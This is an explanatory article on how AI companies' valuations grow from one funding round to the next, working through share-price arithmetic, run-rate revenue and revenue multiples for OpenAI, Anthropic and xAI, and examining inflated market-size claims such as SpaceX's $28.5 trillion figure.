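# How AI company valuations rise from one funding round to the next, and whether each round needs a larger story

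## What does a start-up's valuation measure?

A start-up's valuation is the price of one share in its latest sale to investors, multiplied by all the shares in the company. Newspapers report this figure as what the company is "worth", although nobody has paid that sum and the sale usually covers only a small part of the company. AI companies' valuations have risen very fast. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. One claim about AI companies is that each sale of shares can succeed only if the company tells investors a larger story than it told the last time. Testing that claim requires knowing what can change a valuation.

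### How a funding round works

A start-up is a young company that aims to grow fast. It often spends more than it earns for years and covers the gap by selling new shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), which regulates such sales in the United States, defines a funding round as an occasion when a company raises money from investors on similar terms over a set period. The first is the seed round, in which the buyers are often friends, relatives and "angels", wealthy people who invest their own money. Lettered rounds follow, beginning with Series A and Series B. The typical buyer in these rounds is a venture capital fund, which pools other people's money, buys stakes in young companies and commonly waits ten years or more to sell them. Mutual funds, sovereign wealth funds and large companies may also hold shares.

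The investors examine the company's accounts and contracts before bargaining with its managers and existing shareholders over the price and terms. In a large round, one or a few "lead" investors do most of this and others join them. Four investment firms led Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). Once the parties agree, the company issues new shares to the investors and receives their money. These are usually preferred shares, which have protections that ordinary shares lack. The earlier shareholders keep all their shares but now own a smaller fraction of the company, an effect investors call dilution.

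### Price per share, pre-money and post-money

If a company has 100 million shares and investors agree to pay $10 for each new one, the existing shares are valued at $1 billion, which is the pre-money valuation. The company then sells 25 million new shares for $250 million. It now has 125 million shares, valued at $1.25 billion, which is the post-money valuation. The company is worth $250 million more because it has that much more cash, not because any share has gained value. The new investors own a fifth of the company.

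In a real negotiation the parties often settle the valuation first and work out the share price from it. Warren (2024), in *Pre-money vs. post-money valuations*, a guide for the share-registry firm Carta, gives the relations:

- price per share = pre-money valuation ÷ number of shares before the round
- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

An investor's stake depends on whether the offer refers to the pre-money or post-money valuation. In the SEC's example, an investor offers $250,000 "based upon a $1 million valuation". The investor gets 20% of the company if that valuation is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money.

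By convention, the number of shares is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees may buy later under stock options and shares that the company has only set aside for future options. In an example from the law firm Perkins Coie, a company's founders hold 4 million shares and its option pool holds 2 million. At $0.50 a share, the company's pre-money valuation is $3 million, of which the pool accounts for $1 million.

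In October 2014, the payments company Square sold 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each, for $150 million. It then had 388 million shares of all kinds, so the financial press multiplied that number by $15.46 and reported Square's value as $6 billion. Investors who bought 2.5% of the company had set the reported price of all of it. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, the finance professors Gornall and Strebulaev use this round to show that the formula ignores differences between shares. The new shares carried guarantees that made them worth more than the others. Companies normally announce the post-money figure, which is also called the "headline valuation". Warren describes both the pre-money and post-money figures as expressions of how much investors will pay for a given percentage of a company, rather than exact appraisals of its assets and debts.

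### From one round to the next

The example company ended its first round with 125 million shares and a post-money valuation of $1.25 billion. The table shows two possible next rounds, one at $20 a share and one at $8.

| | First round | Next round at $20 | Next round at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares before the round | 100 million | 125 million | 125 million |
| Pre-money valuation | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
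| New shares | 25 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| New money | $250 million | $500 million | $400 million |
| Post-money valuation | $1.25 billion | $3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Step-up | none | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The advisory firm Stout calculates the step-up as the new pre-money valuation divided by the previous post-money valuation. At $20 a share, that is $2.5 billion divided by $1.25 billion, or 2.0. Dividing the headline figures, $3 billion by $1.25 billion, gives 2.4 because the $3 billion includes the cash just raised.

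A step-up can still overstate the shareholders' gain. If the company had first set aside 10 million more shares for its staff, the same $2.5 billion would have covered 135 million shares. Each would have sold for about $18.50, a rise of 85% rather than the 100% implied by the step-up. The median step-up in American Series A and Series B rounds in 2025 was 1.8, according to records from the data firm PitchBook in *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and Hu, 2026). In 2026, the median was 2.2 for AI companies and 1.6 for others, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026).

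The round at $8 is a down round, meaning that its price per share is lower than the previous round's. Each existing share has lost a fifth of its paper value. The headline valuation still rose from $1.25 billion to $1.4 billion because the company sold so many new shares, so a higher headline valuation doesn't prove that the share price has risen.

Down rounds are the exception, making up 14.3% of American venture deals in 2025 by PitchBook's count. Down and flat rounds together made up 20.9%. The SEC's glossary treats a higher valuation at each round as the general rule. The recorded pattern is so regular partly because a company that cannot get a higher price may put off raising money, which leaves no round to count.

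In a tender offer, investors buy shares from existing holders, usually employees, and the company receives no money. If staff of the example company sold 5 million shares at $20 each, they would receive $100 million, and the company's share count would not change. The sale would still set a new share price, and so a new valuation for the press to report. Two Morgan Stanley bankers point out in the sponsor's pages of the PitchBook report that large private companies can use tender offers to let employees cash in without listing on a stock exchange.

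### Revenue, markets and forecasts

Investors often compare a company's valuation with its sales. When sales are growing fast, the result depends heavily on which sales figure they use. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily by $10 million a month, from $10 million in January to $120 million in December, its revenue for the year is $780 million, but its run-rate revenue, the latest month times twelve, is $1.44 billion.

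The revenue multiple is the valuation divided by revenue. If this company is valued at $3 billion, the multiple is 3.8 on the year's revenue and 2.1 on the run rate. Both are correct, but a comparison between rounds or companies means little unless it uses the same measure of revenue for each.

Run-rate revenue is outside standard accounting rules, and companies define it differently, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes. Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds 12 times a month of subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. This method assumes that a good month's sales will repeat all year. In a post two days earlier, Willison (2026) argued that Anthropic had published its run rates when announcing funding rounds, and that lying to people who had just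 invested $65 billion would be securities fraud. That is a fair reason to believe the sales took place, but it does not show whether they will continue.

The total addressable market, or TAM, is much less closely tied to a company's accounts. It is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer in the market it defines. If 20 million firms could use a product that costs $1,000 a year, the TAM is $20 billion. Companies have the most freedom in how they define the market. In 2019 the ride-hailing company Uber arrived at $6 trillion by counting the value of all travel by private car and public transport worldwide (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). Nolan stresses that a TAM is not a sales forecast. Companies nearing a stock-market listing use the figure to justify the gap between their present revenue and the valuation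 they want.

A projection, by contrast, is a company's own forecast of its revenue or cash flow, and later events can prove it wrong. In 2026, for example, Anthropic told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July.

### Private prices and listed prices

The market capitalization of a company listed on a stock exchange is also its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Many people buy and sell those shares throughout every trading day, and each piece of news can move the price. For a private company, a few parties negotiate the share price, which then stays the same until the next negotiation. Few people buy or sell private shares, and American law restricts the resale of many of them.

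In 2025 the median time between funding rounds was one and a half to two years, depending on the stage, according to Stanford and colleagues. At the end of that year the United States had 857 "unicorns", private companies with valuations above $1 billion, and those valuations were on average more than two and a half years old. They added up to $4.7 trillion. PitchBook estimated that the companies' current value was $4.4 trillion, and that more than a quarter of them were worth less than $1 billion. Start-ups that had last raised money in the boom of 2021 were trading at an average of 68.2% below the price of that round. The most sought-after AI companies raise money so often that their prices are recent, but each price still comes from a small group of buyers.

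Doubters also have less influence on the price of a private company. Investors who think a listed share is too expensive can sell it, or borrow shares and sell those, but if they think the same of a private company and own none of it, they can usually only stay out of the round, so the price reflects the opinion of the people who bought.

A company moves from one kind of pricing to the other through an initial public offering, or IPO, its first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States it must first file a registration statement, typically on Form S-1. The main part of this form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks to buyers. The filing must include audited accounts, according to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), so outsiders can check run rates against figures that an independent accountant has examined. Anthropic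 submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, and filed publicly on October 26. The public filing disclosed its finances in full for the first time, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The price range was still blank on the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Investment banks known as underwriters fill that gap by asking large clients how many shares they would buy and at what price, then recommending a figure to the company. The result is a negotiated estimate, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, and the shares often close well above or below it soon after trading begins. Early market prices should also be read with some caution, because only a small part of the company trades at first. Founders, employees and early investors typically agree not to sell for 180 days.

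### Two versions of the claim

A "story" here means the account of a company's future that justifies its price: how large its market will be, what share it will win, and when. A rough calculation shows how a story becomes a valuation.

Suppose investors see a one-in-ten chance that a company will have a tenth of a $100 billion-a-year market in ten years, and expect it to be worth nothing otherwise. If it succeeds, its revenue would be $10 billion a year, and at five times revenue it would be worth $50 billion. Its expected value in ten years is therefore $5 billion. Discounting that by 15% a year, the return the investors want, divides it by about four. The company is then worth about $1.25 billion today, the post-money figure in the example above, if we ignore any shares it sells in the meantime.

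Any one of several changes would double that price. The promised market could grow to $200 billion. The company's expected share could rise from a tenth to a fifth, or good early sales could raise the odds of success from one in ten to one in five. Investors could accept a return of 7% a year instead of 15%. Or five years could pass with every expectation unchanged, because the payoff would then be five years closer.

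The weak version of the claim that each round needs a larger story is that a higher price requires higher expectations. This is nearly true by arithmetic, though a price can also rise because time has passed or because investors accept a lower return. Time adds little when rounds are close together. Anthropic held rounds in February and May 2026, and a return of 15% a year adds less than 4% over three months. If the price doubles in that time, someone has almost certainly become more hopeful, but that could be because the company has sold more than anyone expected.

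The strong version of the claim is that a higher price requires a larger promised market. A single round in which the price rose while the company's stated market stayed the same would refute this as a universal rule. Several rounds in which both rose together would support it, but more weakly, since a company might announce a bigger market for other reasons, or because its price had already risen.

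In the calculation above, a company certain to win the entire $100 billion market would be worth about $125 billion today. With the same multiple and required return, better sales or odds could not raise the price above that ceiling. Only a larger market could, so the strong version must hold there. How far it applies to a real company depends on how close the company's price already is to its own ceiling.

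## How much have AI valuations risen, and how much of the rise is revenue?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised money at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024 and $852 billion in March 2026, 5.4 times as high. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, nearly 16 times as high. Both companies' revenue grew faster than their valuations over those periods, so investors were paying less per dollar of revenue at the end than at the start. The pattern is less consistent from one round to the next, and comparing valuation with revenue isn't useful for companies that sell almost nothing.

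### The record

The table lists the main funding rounds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "Sales pace" is annual revenue around the time of the round, and the multiple is the valuation divided by the sales pace.

| | Money raised | Valuation | Sales pace | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | $3.6 billion | 43.6 |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | about $8.6 billion (estimate) | about 35 |
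| October 2025 | none (staff sold shares) | $500 billion | about $15 billion (estimate) | about 33 |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | $24 billion | 35.5 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | about $2.3 billion (estimate) | about 27 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | above $5 billion | at most 36.6 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27.1 |
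| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | above $47 billion | at most 20.5 |
| **xAI** | | | | |
| January 2026 | $20 billion | about $230 billion (press reports) | about $0.5 billion (estimate) | about 460 |
| February 2026 | none (merger) | $250 billion | about $0.5 billion (estimate) | about 500 |

Fortune's *IT’S OFFICIAL* (2024) puts OpenAI's August revenue at $300 million. Multiplying that by twelve gives an annual pace of $3.6 billion for October 2024. OpenAI's announcement of its March 2025 round, *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), gives no revenue figure, but RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* reports that the company took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of that year. Doubling that gives about $8.6 billion, a reasonable estimate of the annual pace in March because the round fell in the middle of the half-year.

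The $500 billion valuation comes from a tender offer in which current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*). OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. If annualized revenue grew steadily from $8.6 billion at the end of March to $20 billion at the end of December, it would have been about $15 billion in October. OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month when it announced its $122 billion round.

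Anthropic's March 2025 valuation comes from Garfinkle (2025), in *AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months*. The economist Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, collected the company's own figures for its three later rounds. The annual revenue pace in the table for March 2025 is twice the first-half revenue of $1.16 billion, which Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, took from the company's prospectus. Anthropic was growing so fast that its pace when the round closed may have been well below that average, in which case the true multiple was above 27.

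xAI's figures are the weakest. The company announced the size of its January 2026 round but not the valuation, as Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Raises $20B In Series E Funding Round* (2026) noted, and the $230 billion comes from an earlier CNBC report.

### New money and repricing

OpenAI's latest round, announced in two stages, shows how much of a rise in a headline valuation can be new money. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, for a total of $840 billion, the valuation that PitchBook (2026) used. By the end of March, more investors had joined, bringing the new investment to $122 billion and the headline valuation to $852 billion. That $12 billion increase was all new money, because the pre-money valuation had stayed at $730 billion.

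Between the October 2025 share sale and March 2026, OpenAI's headline valuation rose by $352 billion. New money accounts for $122 billion of this, and the other $230 billion is repricing, meaning that investors valued the existing company more highly. The March headline valuation was 1.7 times the October one, while the step-up, which leaves out the new money, was 1.46 times.

The same subtraction works over longer periods. OpenAI's valuation rose by $695 billion from October 2024 to March 2026, of which $162 billion was new money and $533 billion was repricing. Anthropic's rose by about $904 billion from March 2025 to May 2026, of which $108 billion, about an eighth, was new money and roughly $796 billion was repricing. These repricing figures are slightly too high if the companies issued other shares between rounds, for example to staff.

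Anthropic's three step-ups in this period were about 2.8, 1.9 and 2.4, close to the median of 2.2 that The Next Web reported for AI companies in 2026. But Anthropic had all three in little more than a year, while a typical start-up waits one and a half to two years for one.

The announced totals also included earlier commitments and money not yet paid. OpenAI described its $122 billion as "committed capital". Amazon promised $50 billion of it, but $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without that $35 billion, the same pre-money valuation would give a post-money valuation of $817 billion. The $65 billion that Anthropic announced in May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed.

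### Splitting the rise into revenue and the multiple

By the definition of the revenue multiple, changes between two rounds must obey this rule:

growth in valuation = growth in revenue × change in the multiple

Each term is the later figure divided by the earlier one. If a company's revenue triples and its valuation doubles, its multiple falls to two-thirds of what it was. The table applies the rule to Anthropic and OpenAI.

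| | Valuation | Sales pace | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 to February 2026 | × 2.1 | × 2.8 | × 0.74 |
| Anthropic, February to May 2026 | × 2.5 | × 3.4 | × 0.76 |
| **Anthropic, September 2025 to May 2026** | **× 5.3** | **× 9.4** | **× 0.56** |
| OpenAI, October 2024 to March 2025 | × 1.9 | × 2.4 | × 0.80 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 to March 2026 | × 2.8 | × 2.8 | × 1.02 |
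| **OpenAI, October 2024 to March 2026** | **× 5.4** | **× 6.7** | **× 0.81** |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $5 billion to $47 billion between September 2025 and May 2026, while the ratio of its valuation to that revenue fell from 36.6 to 20.5. Revenue growth therefore accounts for more than the whole rise in its valuation. If investors had still valued the company at 36.6 times revenue in May, it would have been worth about $1.7 trillion instead of $965 billion.

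Anthropic's valuation tripled between its March and September 2025 rounds, but it is less clear whether its multiple rose or fell. It rose only if annualized sales in March were above $1.7 billion, and first-half revenue alone isn't enough to determine that. Of the intervals on record for the two companies, this is the only one in which investors may have become willing to pay noticeably more for each dollar of sales.

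The ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its annualized sales fell from about 44 in October 2024 to about 35 in March 2025. It hardly changed over the following year, because the valuation and sales grew at almost the same rate. Excluding the money raised in each round, the valuation was about 30 times annualized sales in both March 2025 and March 2026.

The split is arithmetic and doesn't show what caused the rise. Investors may have paid more because sales had grown, or because of a new model that also raised sales. They may also have already expected most of the growth, in which case something else raised the price.

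### Companies with few sales

xAI shows how the method fails when revenue is small. The investment-research site Sacra estimates that the company ended 2025 with annualized revenue of about $500 million, not counting advertising on the social network X. At a valuation of $230 billion that is a multiple of 460. If the estimate is too high or too low by $250 million, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 310 to 920. A change in it between two rounds would mostly reflect errors in the estimate.

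It is also unclear which sales to count. xAI acquired X in March 2025 for $33 billion in shares (Fortune, 2026), so later valuations of xAI cover a social network as well as an AI laboratory. X's subscriptions alone reached $1 billion a year in February 2026, according to Sacra. Counting them would bring the multiple down to 250 or less, and counting advertising would lower it further. Comparing xAI's valuations before and after the takeover would also mix the change in xAI's own value with the value of X.

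xAI's last valuation as a separate company did not come from a funding round. In February 2026 Musk combined it with SpaceX, his rocket company, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk led both companies, so this was not a price that outside investors had bargained for. It may not have been a rise either. If the $230 billion reported in January was a pre-money valuation, adding the $20 billion raised gives exactly $250 billion.

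The multiple is undefined for a laboratory with no revenue, but investors can still set a price from the size of a possible payoff and the odds of reaching it. If they decide after a promising experiment or a famous hire that the odds have risen from 2% to 4%, the price doubles, even though the laboratory still has no revenue. Tom Biegala, a founding partner of the venture capital firm Bison Ventures, told Garfinkle that investors in new model developers were paying for "option value", the chance that a company becomes the next OpenAI or Anthropic. He expected many of those companies never to grow into their valuations.

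Firms that build applications on AI models do have customers, and some of their valuations rose even faster than those of model developers. The figures below are from Garfinkle.

| | Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cursor** (programming tool) | end of 2024 | not given | $2.6 billion |
| | June 2025 | $900 million | $10 billion |
| | November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion |
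| **Mercor** (recruiting) | February 2025 | $100 million | $2 billion |
| | October 2025 | $350 million | $10 billion |

If these are post-money valuations, as headline figures usually are, Cursor's step-ups were 3.5x and 2.7x, and Mercor's was 4.8x. Very little of the rise was new money. For example, Mercor's valuation rose by $8 billion in a round that raised $350 million.

Revenue's share of the rise is harder to establish. Cursor's annual recurring revenue, which is its subscription revenue at an annualized rate, went from zero to $100 million in one year. If it reached that level by the end of 2024, its valuation was then 26 times that revenue, and revenue would have had to grow to about $1.1 billion by November 2025 to keep the same multiple. Terrence Rohan, an investor at Otherwise Fund, told Garfinkle that revenue growth at select companies was "without precedent". Garfinkle agreed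 that the numbers were impressive but advised treating recurring-revenue figures with suspicion.

The speed of a rise in valuation is poor evidence of its cause. Valuations could also rise quickly before the AI boom. The security company Wiz went from $1.7 billion in May 2021 to $6 billion that October, at a time when, in Biegala's view, start-ups were often raising money without having made any real progress.

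### How reliable are the run rates?

The split for Anthropic rests on run rates that the company announced itself, which can now be checked against its prospectus. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, according to Tully. Four times that is $46.4 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate it announced in the middle of the quarter. The sales were real, and they lasted at least until the end of June.

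Multiples based on a full year's revenue are much higher than multiples based on run rate. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was just under $4.6 billion. Its February 2026 valuation was 27 times its run rate at the time, but 83 times its 2025 revenue. The higher multiple is the right one for comparing it with a listed company valued on past annual revenue.

Anthropic also gave two of its run rates only as "above" a figure, $5 billion in August 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026. The multiples of 36.6 and 20.5 are therefore upper limits, and the growth of 9.4 times is approximate. If the August run rate was $6 billion, the September multiple was about 30 and the run rate then grew about eightfold. The multiple fell even allowing for this uncertainty. A September multiple of 20.5 would have required an August run rate of about $8.9 billion, roughly the level Anthropic reached four months later. Futurum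 Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the run rate at the end of 2025 at $9 billion, and Fortune (2026), reporting on the May round, puts it at $10 billion.

A more serious problem, which Peterson points out, is that investors may settle a valuation well before a company announces it, and may know different things at each date. Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in May. If investors in the May round agreed on the price when they had only the April figure, they were paying 32 times revenue. The multiple would then have risen from 27 in February rather than fallen. The decline since September 2025 is more certain, because even 32 is below that round's multiple of 36.6, though only by a little if the August run rate was higher than $5 billion.

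Augment notes that some companies annualize bookings, which are orders customers have placed, instead of revenue already earned. Figures from the same company may also differ. Friar put OpenAI's annualized revenue for 2024 at $6 billion, but two months later OpenAI wrote that it had been generating $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024, or $4 billion a year. Friar's figure may be based on the final month and the later one on a whole quarter. Growth to $20 billion in 2025 is 3.3-fold from the first figure and 5-fold from the second.

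#### Sales through cloud companies

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which keeps part of the payment. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accountants call the first method gross and the second net. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that American accounting rules allow both, and that the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer.

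OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently, and the difference has misled the press. In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. Mills found that the higher figure came from an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's sales would be under Anthropic's method, and that OpenAI's usual method gave $50 billion.

The difference in revenue accounting affects any comparison between the two companies' multiples. OpenAI's multiple was 35.5 in March 2026, and Anthropic's was 20.5 in May. If gross accounting had raised OpenAI's March revenue by 40%, as in September, its multiple would have been about 25, and two-thirds of the gap would disappear. But the 40% may not have applied in March, and Peterson concluded that there was too little public information to adjust the figures consistently.

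Subtracting partners' share of revenue changes Anthropic's multiple less. The Chinese journalist 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relays figures that Reuters took from a confidential version of the prospectus. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic paid them about 16 cents of each dollar that came through them, or $351 million. Subtracting such payments would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8% and raise its May multiple from 20.5 to about 22. OpenAI's partners must keep a larger share than Anthropic's do, because a $20 billion difference would mean that they kept 29 cents of each dollar even if all of OpenAI's $70 billion had come through them.

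OpenAI has told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to the same Reuters reporting. Anthropic replies that it is the principal party in these sales and that the rules require it to record the full amount. Whoever is right, the dispute has little bearing on Anthropic's growth, because the jump in cloud sales from 11% to 47% of revenue would have exaggerated growth by only about 6%, while the run rate rose more than ninefold.

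### Why a falling multiple does not prove that a price is fair

A company's revenue multiple, its valuation divided by its annual revenue, normally falls as the company grows, because more of the growth that investors paid for has already happened. Suppose investors expect a company to have revenue of $100 billion in five years and to be worth five times that, or $500 billion. If they want a return of 15% a year, they will pay about $249 billion today. If current revenue is $10 billion, the multiple is about 25 today and would fall to 5 over the five years.

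A year later, the company's sales have reached $25 billion, and investors still expect $100 billion at the original date, now four years away. They will pay $286 billion, or 11 times revenue. The multiple has more than halved, although investors are no more cautious than before. The split would attribute more than all of the 15% rise in the valuation to revenue, which has grown to 2.5 times its earlier level. But investors had already expected that growth, so the valuation has risen only because the payoff is a year closer.

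The example also shows how much Anthropic's investors must have changed their expectations. Multiplying the step-ups of February and May 2026 puts the share price at about 4.5 times its September 2025 level, if the company issued no other shares in between. At the same 15% annual return, nine months explains a rise of about 11%. To explain the rest, the payoff investors expected, weighted by its likelihood, must have become about four times as large, or they must have accepted a much lower return. Sales that beat expectations are an obvious reason for investors to become far more optimistic about the future, which they did while the multiple was falling.

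A fall in the multiple also doesn't show that the earlier one was sensible. If a company is worth ten times its revenue, a drop from 37 to 20.5 times revenue still leaves its shares priced at about twice what they are worth. The right multiple depends on future growth and profit, which can't be determined from past revenue.

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation was 35.5 times its annualized revenue in March 2026. By that autumn, when the company was in talks to raise the valuation, annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion, so $852 billion was only 17 times sales. That looks cheaper, but revenue at the end of November was unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two flat months may mean little. If sales did stop growing, though, 17 times revenue would be much harder to justify than 35.5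 times was when sales were doubling within a year.

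## How have the stated market sizes grown?

Whether a revenue multiple is reasonable depends on how much further sales can grow. Companies present their total addressable market, or TAM, as the limit. Uber put its market at about $6 trillion a year in 2019. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had taken over xAI three months earlier, put its own at $28.5 trillion. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would tell investors its market exceeded $30 trillion. Much of the increase comes from counting different things, mainly wages instead of software budgets. The figures rise from one company to the next, but there are too few to show whether any single company's stated market grew between rounds.

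### Three ways to calculate a TAM

Suppose a start-up sells an AI assistant to accountants in a country with a million accountants. The table shows, with invented figures, how the start-up could calculate its market size.

| Method | Calculation | TAM |
|---|---|---|
| Industry total | what accountants' employers already spend on software | $2 billion |
| Customers times price | 1 million accountants × $1,200 a year | $1.2 billion |
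| Value of the work replaced | 1 million accountants × $80,000 in wages | $80 billion |

The industry total is the easiest to check because customers already spend the money, but it leaves out any new spending a product creates. Multiplying customers by a price allows for new spending, but the company chooses the price and decides who counts as a possible customer. Counting the value of the work gives by far the largest figure, because employers spend 40 times as much on accountants as on accounting software.

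The market would be $80 billion only if the assistant could do everything an accountant does and employers paid as much for it as for a person, but at that price they would have little reason to switch. If the assistant could do half the work at a tenth of the wage, the market would be $4 billion, which is twice the software budget but a twentieth of the wage bill. Cheaper accounting might also lead firms to buy more of it, which would raise the figure.

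### From software budgets to wages

The argument for counting wages in the market size is that AI companies now sell finished work rather than tools for doing it. Business software made employees more productive but rarely replaced them, so its suppliers competed for the software budget. AI models can draft a legal document, or write and review code, from start to finish. Alex Brunicki, a co-founder of the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

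Pricing also matters because business software is often priced per user, so a customer that cuts its staff also cuts its software bill. A supplier that charges by usage or by result avoids that problem, and the customer can compare the price per result with the wage of the person who used to produce it. SpaceX sells the business versions of its Grok models by licence, consumption or outcome, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

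Anthropic's reported figure relies on this argument. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) relays the Journal's report that Anthropic started from the full scope of work that AI models could complete. The Journal attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion the year before, less than a twelfth of Anthropic's figure.

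Anthropic published its prospectus two months after the Journal's report. The cover of *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, describes the share sale and the company's governance but gives no market size. This is weak evidence about whether the full prospectus gives one, since SpaceX put its market size in the body of its prospectus, not on the cover. The $30 trillion figure is therefore best read as the Journal's account of what Anthropic planned to tell investors, not as a figure from the filing.

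### What is in SpaceX's $28.5 trillion?

SpaceX published an estimate of $28.5 trillion for its total addressable market, which it called the largest "in human history". Fortune (2026) reported the breakdown when the company filed its prospectus in May: $370 billion for space, $1.6 trillion for internet and mobile connections, and $26.5 trillion for AI. The estimates exclude China and Russia. In *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, the investment newsletter capefearadvisors tried to rebuild each part from the sources SpaceX cites.

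| Part | Stated size | Share of total | The newsletter's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | 1% | industry total for spacecraft, launches and related services |
| Broadband | $870 billion | 3% | 1.75 billion households × $42 a month |
| Mobile | $740 billion | 3% | 6.5 billion devices × $9.50 a month |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% | 126.5 million AI chips rented out at $3.33 an hour |
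| AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 3% | 5.5 billion people × about $11.75 a month |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% | industry total |
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | 80% | the world's whole digital economy |

The monthly prices are the newsletter's own estimates. They reproduce SpaceX's totals closely, but so would many other combinations of price and number of customers. They are useful for showing what the totals would require. To reach $760 billion, for example, everyone aged ten or over outside China and Russia would have to pay nearly $12 a month for AI. SpaceX's broadband service had 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026, equal to about 0.6% of the households in the reconstruction.

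The infrastructure estimate depends heavily on the rental price of chips, which has been falling. The newsletter starts from a forecast of data centers' electricity demand in 2030, works out how many chips that power could run, and multiplies by a 2025 rental price. The result is $2.95 trillion, so the inputs need some adjustment to reach SpaceX's $2.4 trillion. Renting one of these chips cost about $8 an hour in early 2023 and $3.33 by late 2025. At $1.75 an hour, SpaceX's figure would fall to about $1.3 trillion.

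#### The enterprise figure

Four-fifths of the total comes from "enterprise applications", a business in which SpaceX has almost no revenue, according to the newsletter capefearadvisors. The newsletter traces the $22.7 trillion to *Digital Economy Trends 2026*, a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia and five other countries founded in 2020. According to the newsletter, the report's figure covers all economic activity that depends on digital technology or is much improved by it, including online shopping, digital banking, streaming and the telephone industry. That figure is about a fifth of world output.

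This is plausible but unproven. The organization's report is one of 41 sources that SpaceX lists at the front of its prospectus, and its name already appeared in SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated March 30. But the list doesn't show which figures came from which source. In a passage on risks that the newsletter quotes, SpaceX says it based its AI estimates partly on forecasts of demand for computing, including some from the research organization RAND, and partly on its own assumptions about prices and use. The passage doesn't mention the digital economy.

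There are also reasons to doubt the newsletter's matching. It attributes the advertising figure to S&P Global Market Intelligence's measurement of advertising spending, but the only S&P report on SpaceX's list is about data centers' demand for electricity. The list is incomplete, so the newsletter may still be right about the source. A total for the world's digital economy would also include China and Russia, which SpaceX says it left out.

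If the newsletter is right, the total also includes some money twice. A measure of the whole digital economy covers telephone and internet services, data centers, AI subscriptions and online advertising. SpaceX's separate figures for those businesses add up to $5.4 trillion, and some or all of that would appear again in the $22.7 trillion.

Some double counting is likely even if the enterprise figure has another source. A company that sells an AI application pays for the chips that run it and recovers that cost from its customers. Adding chip rental to application sales therefore counts the same money twice. If SpaceX ran its own applications on its own chips, it would collect that money only once.

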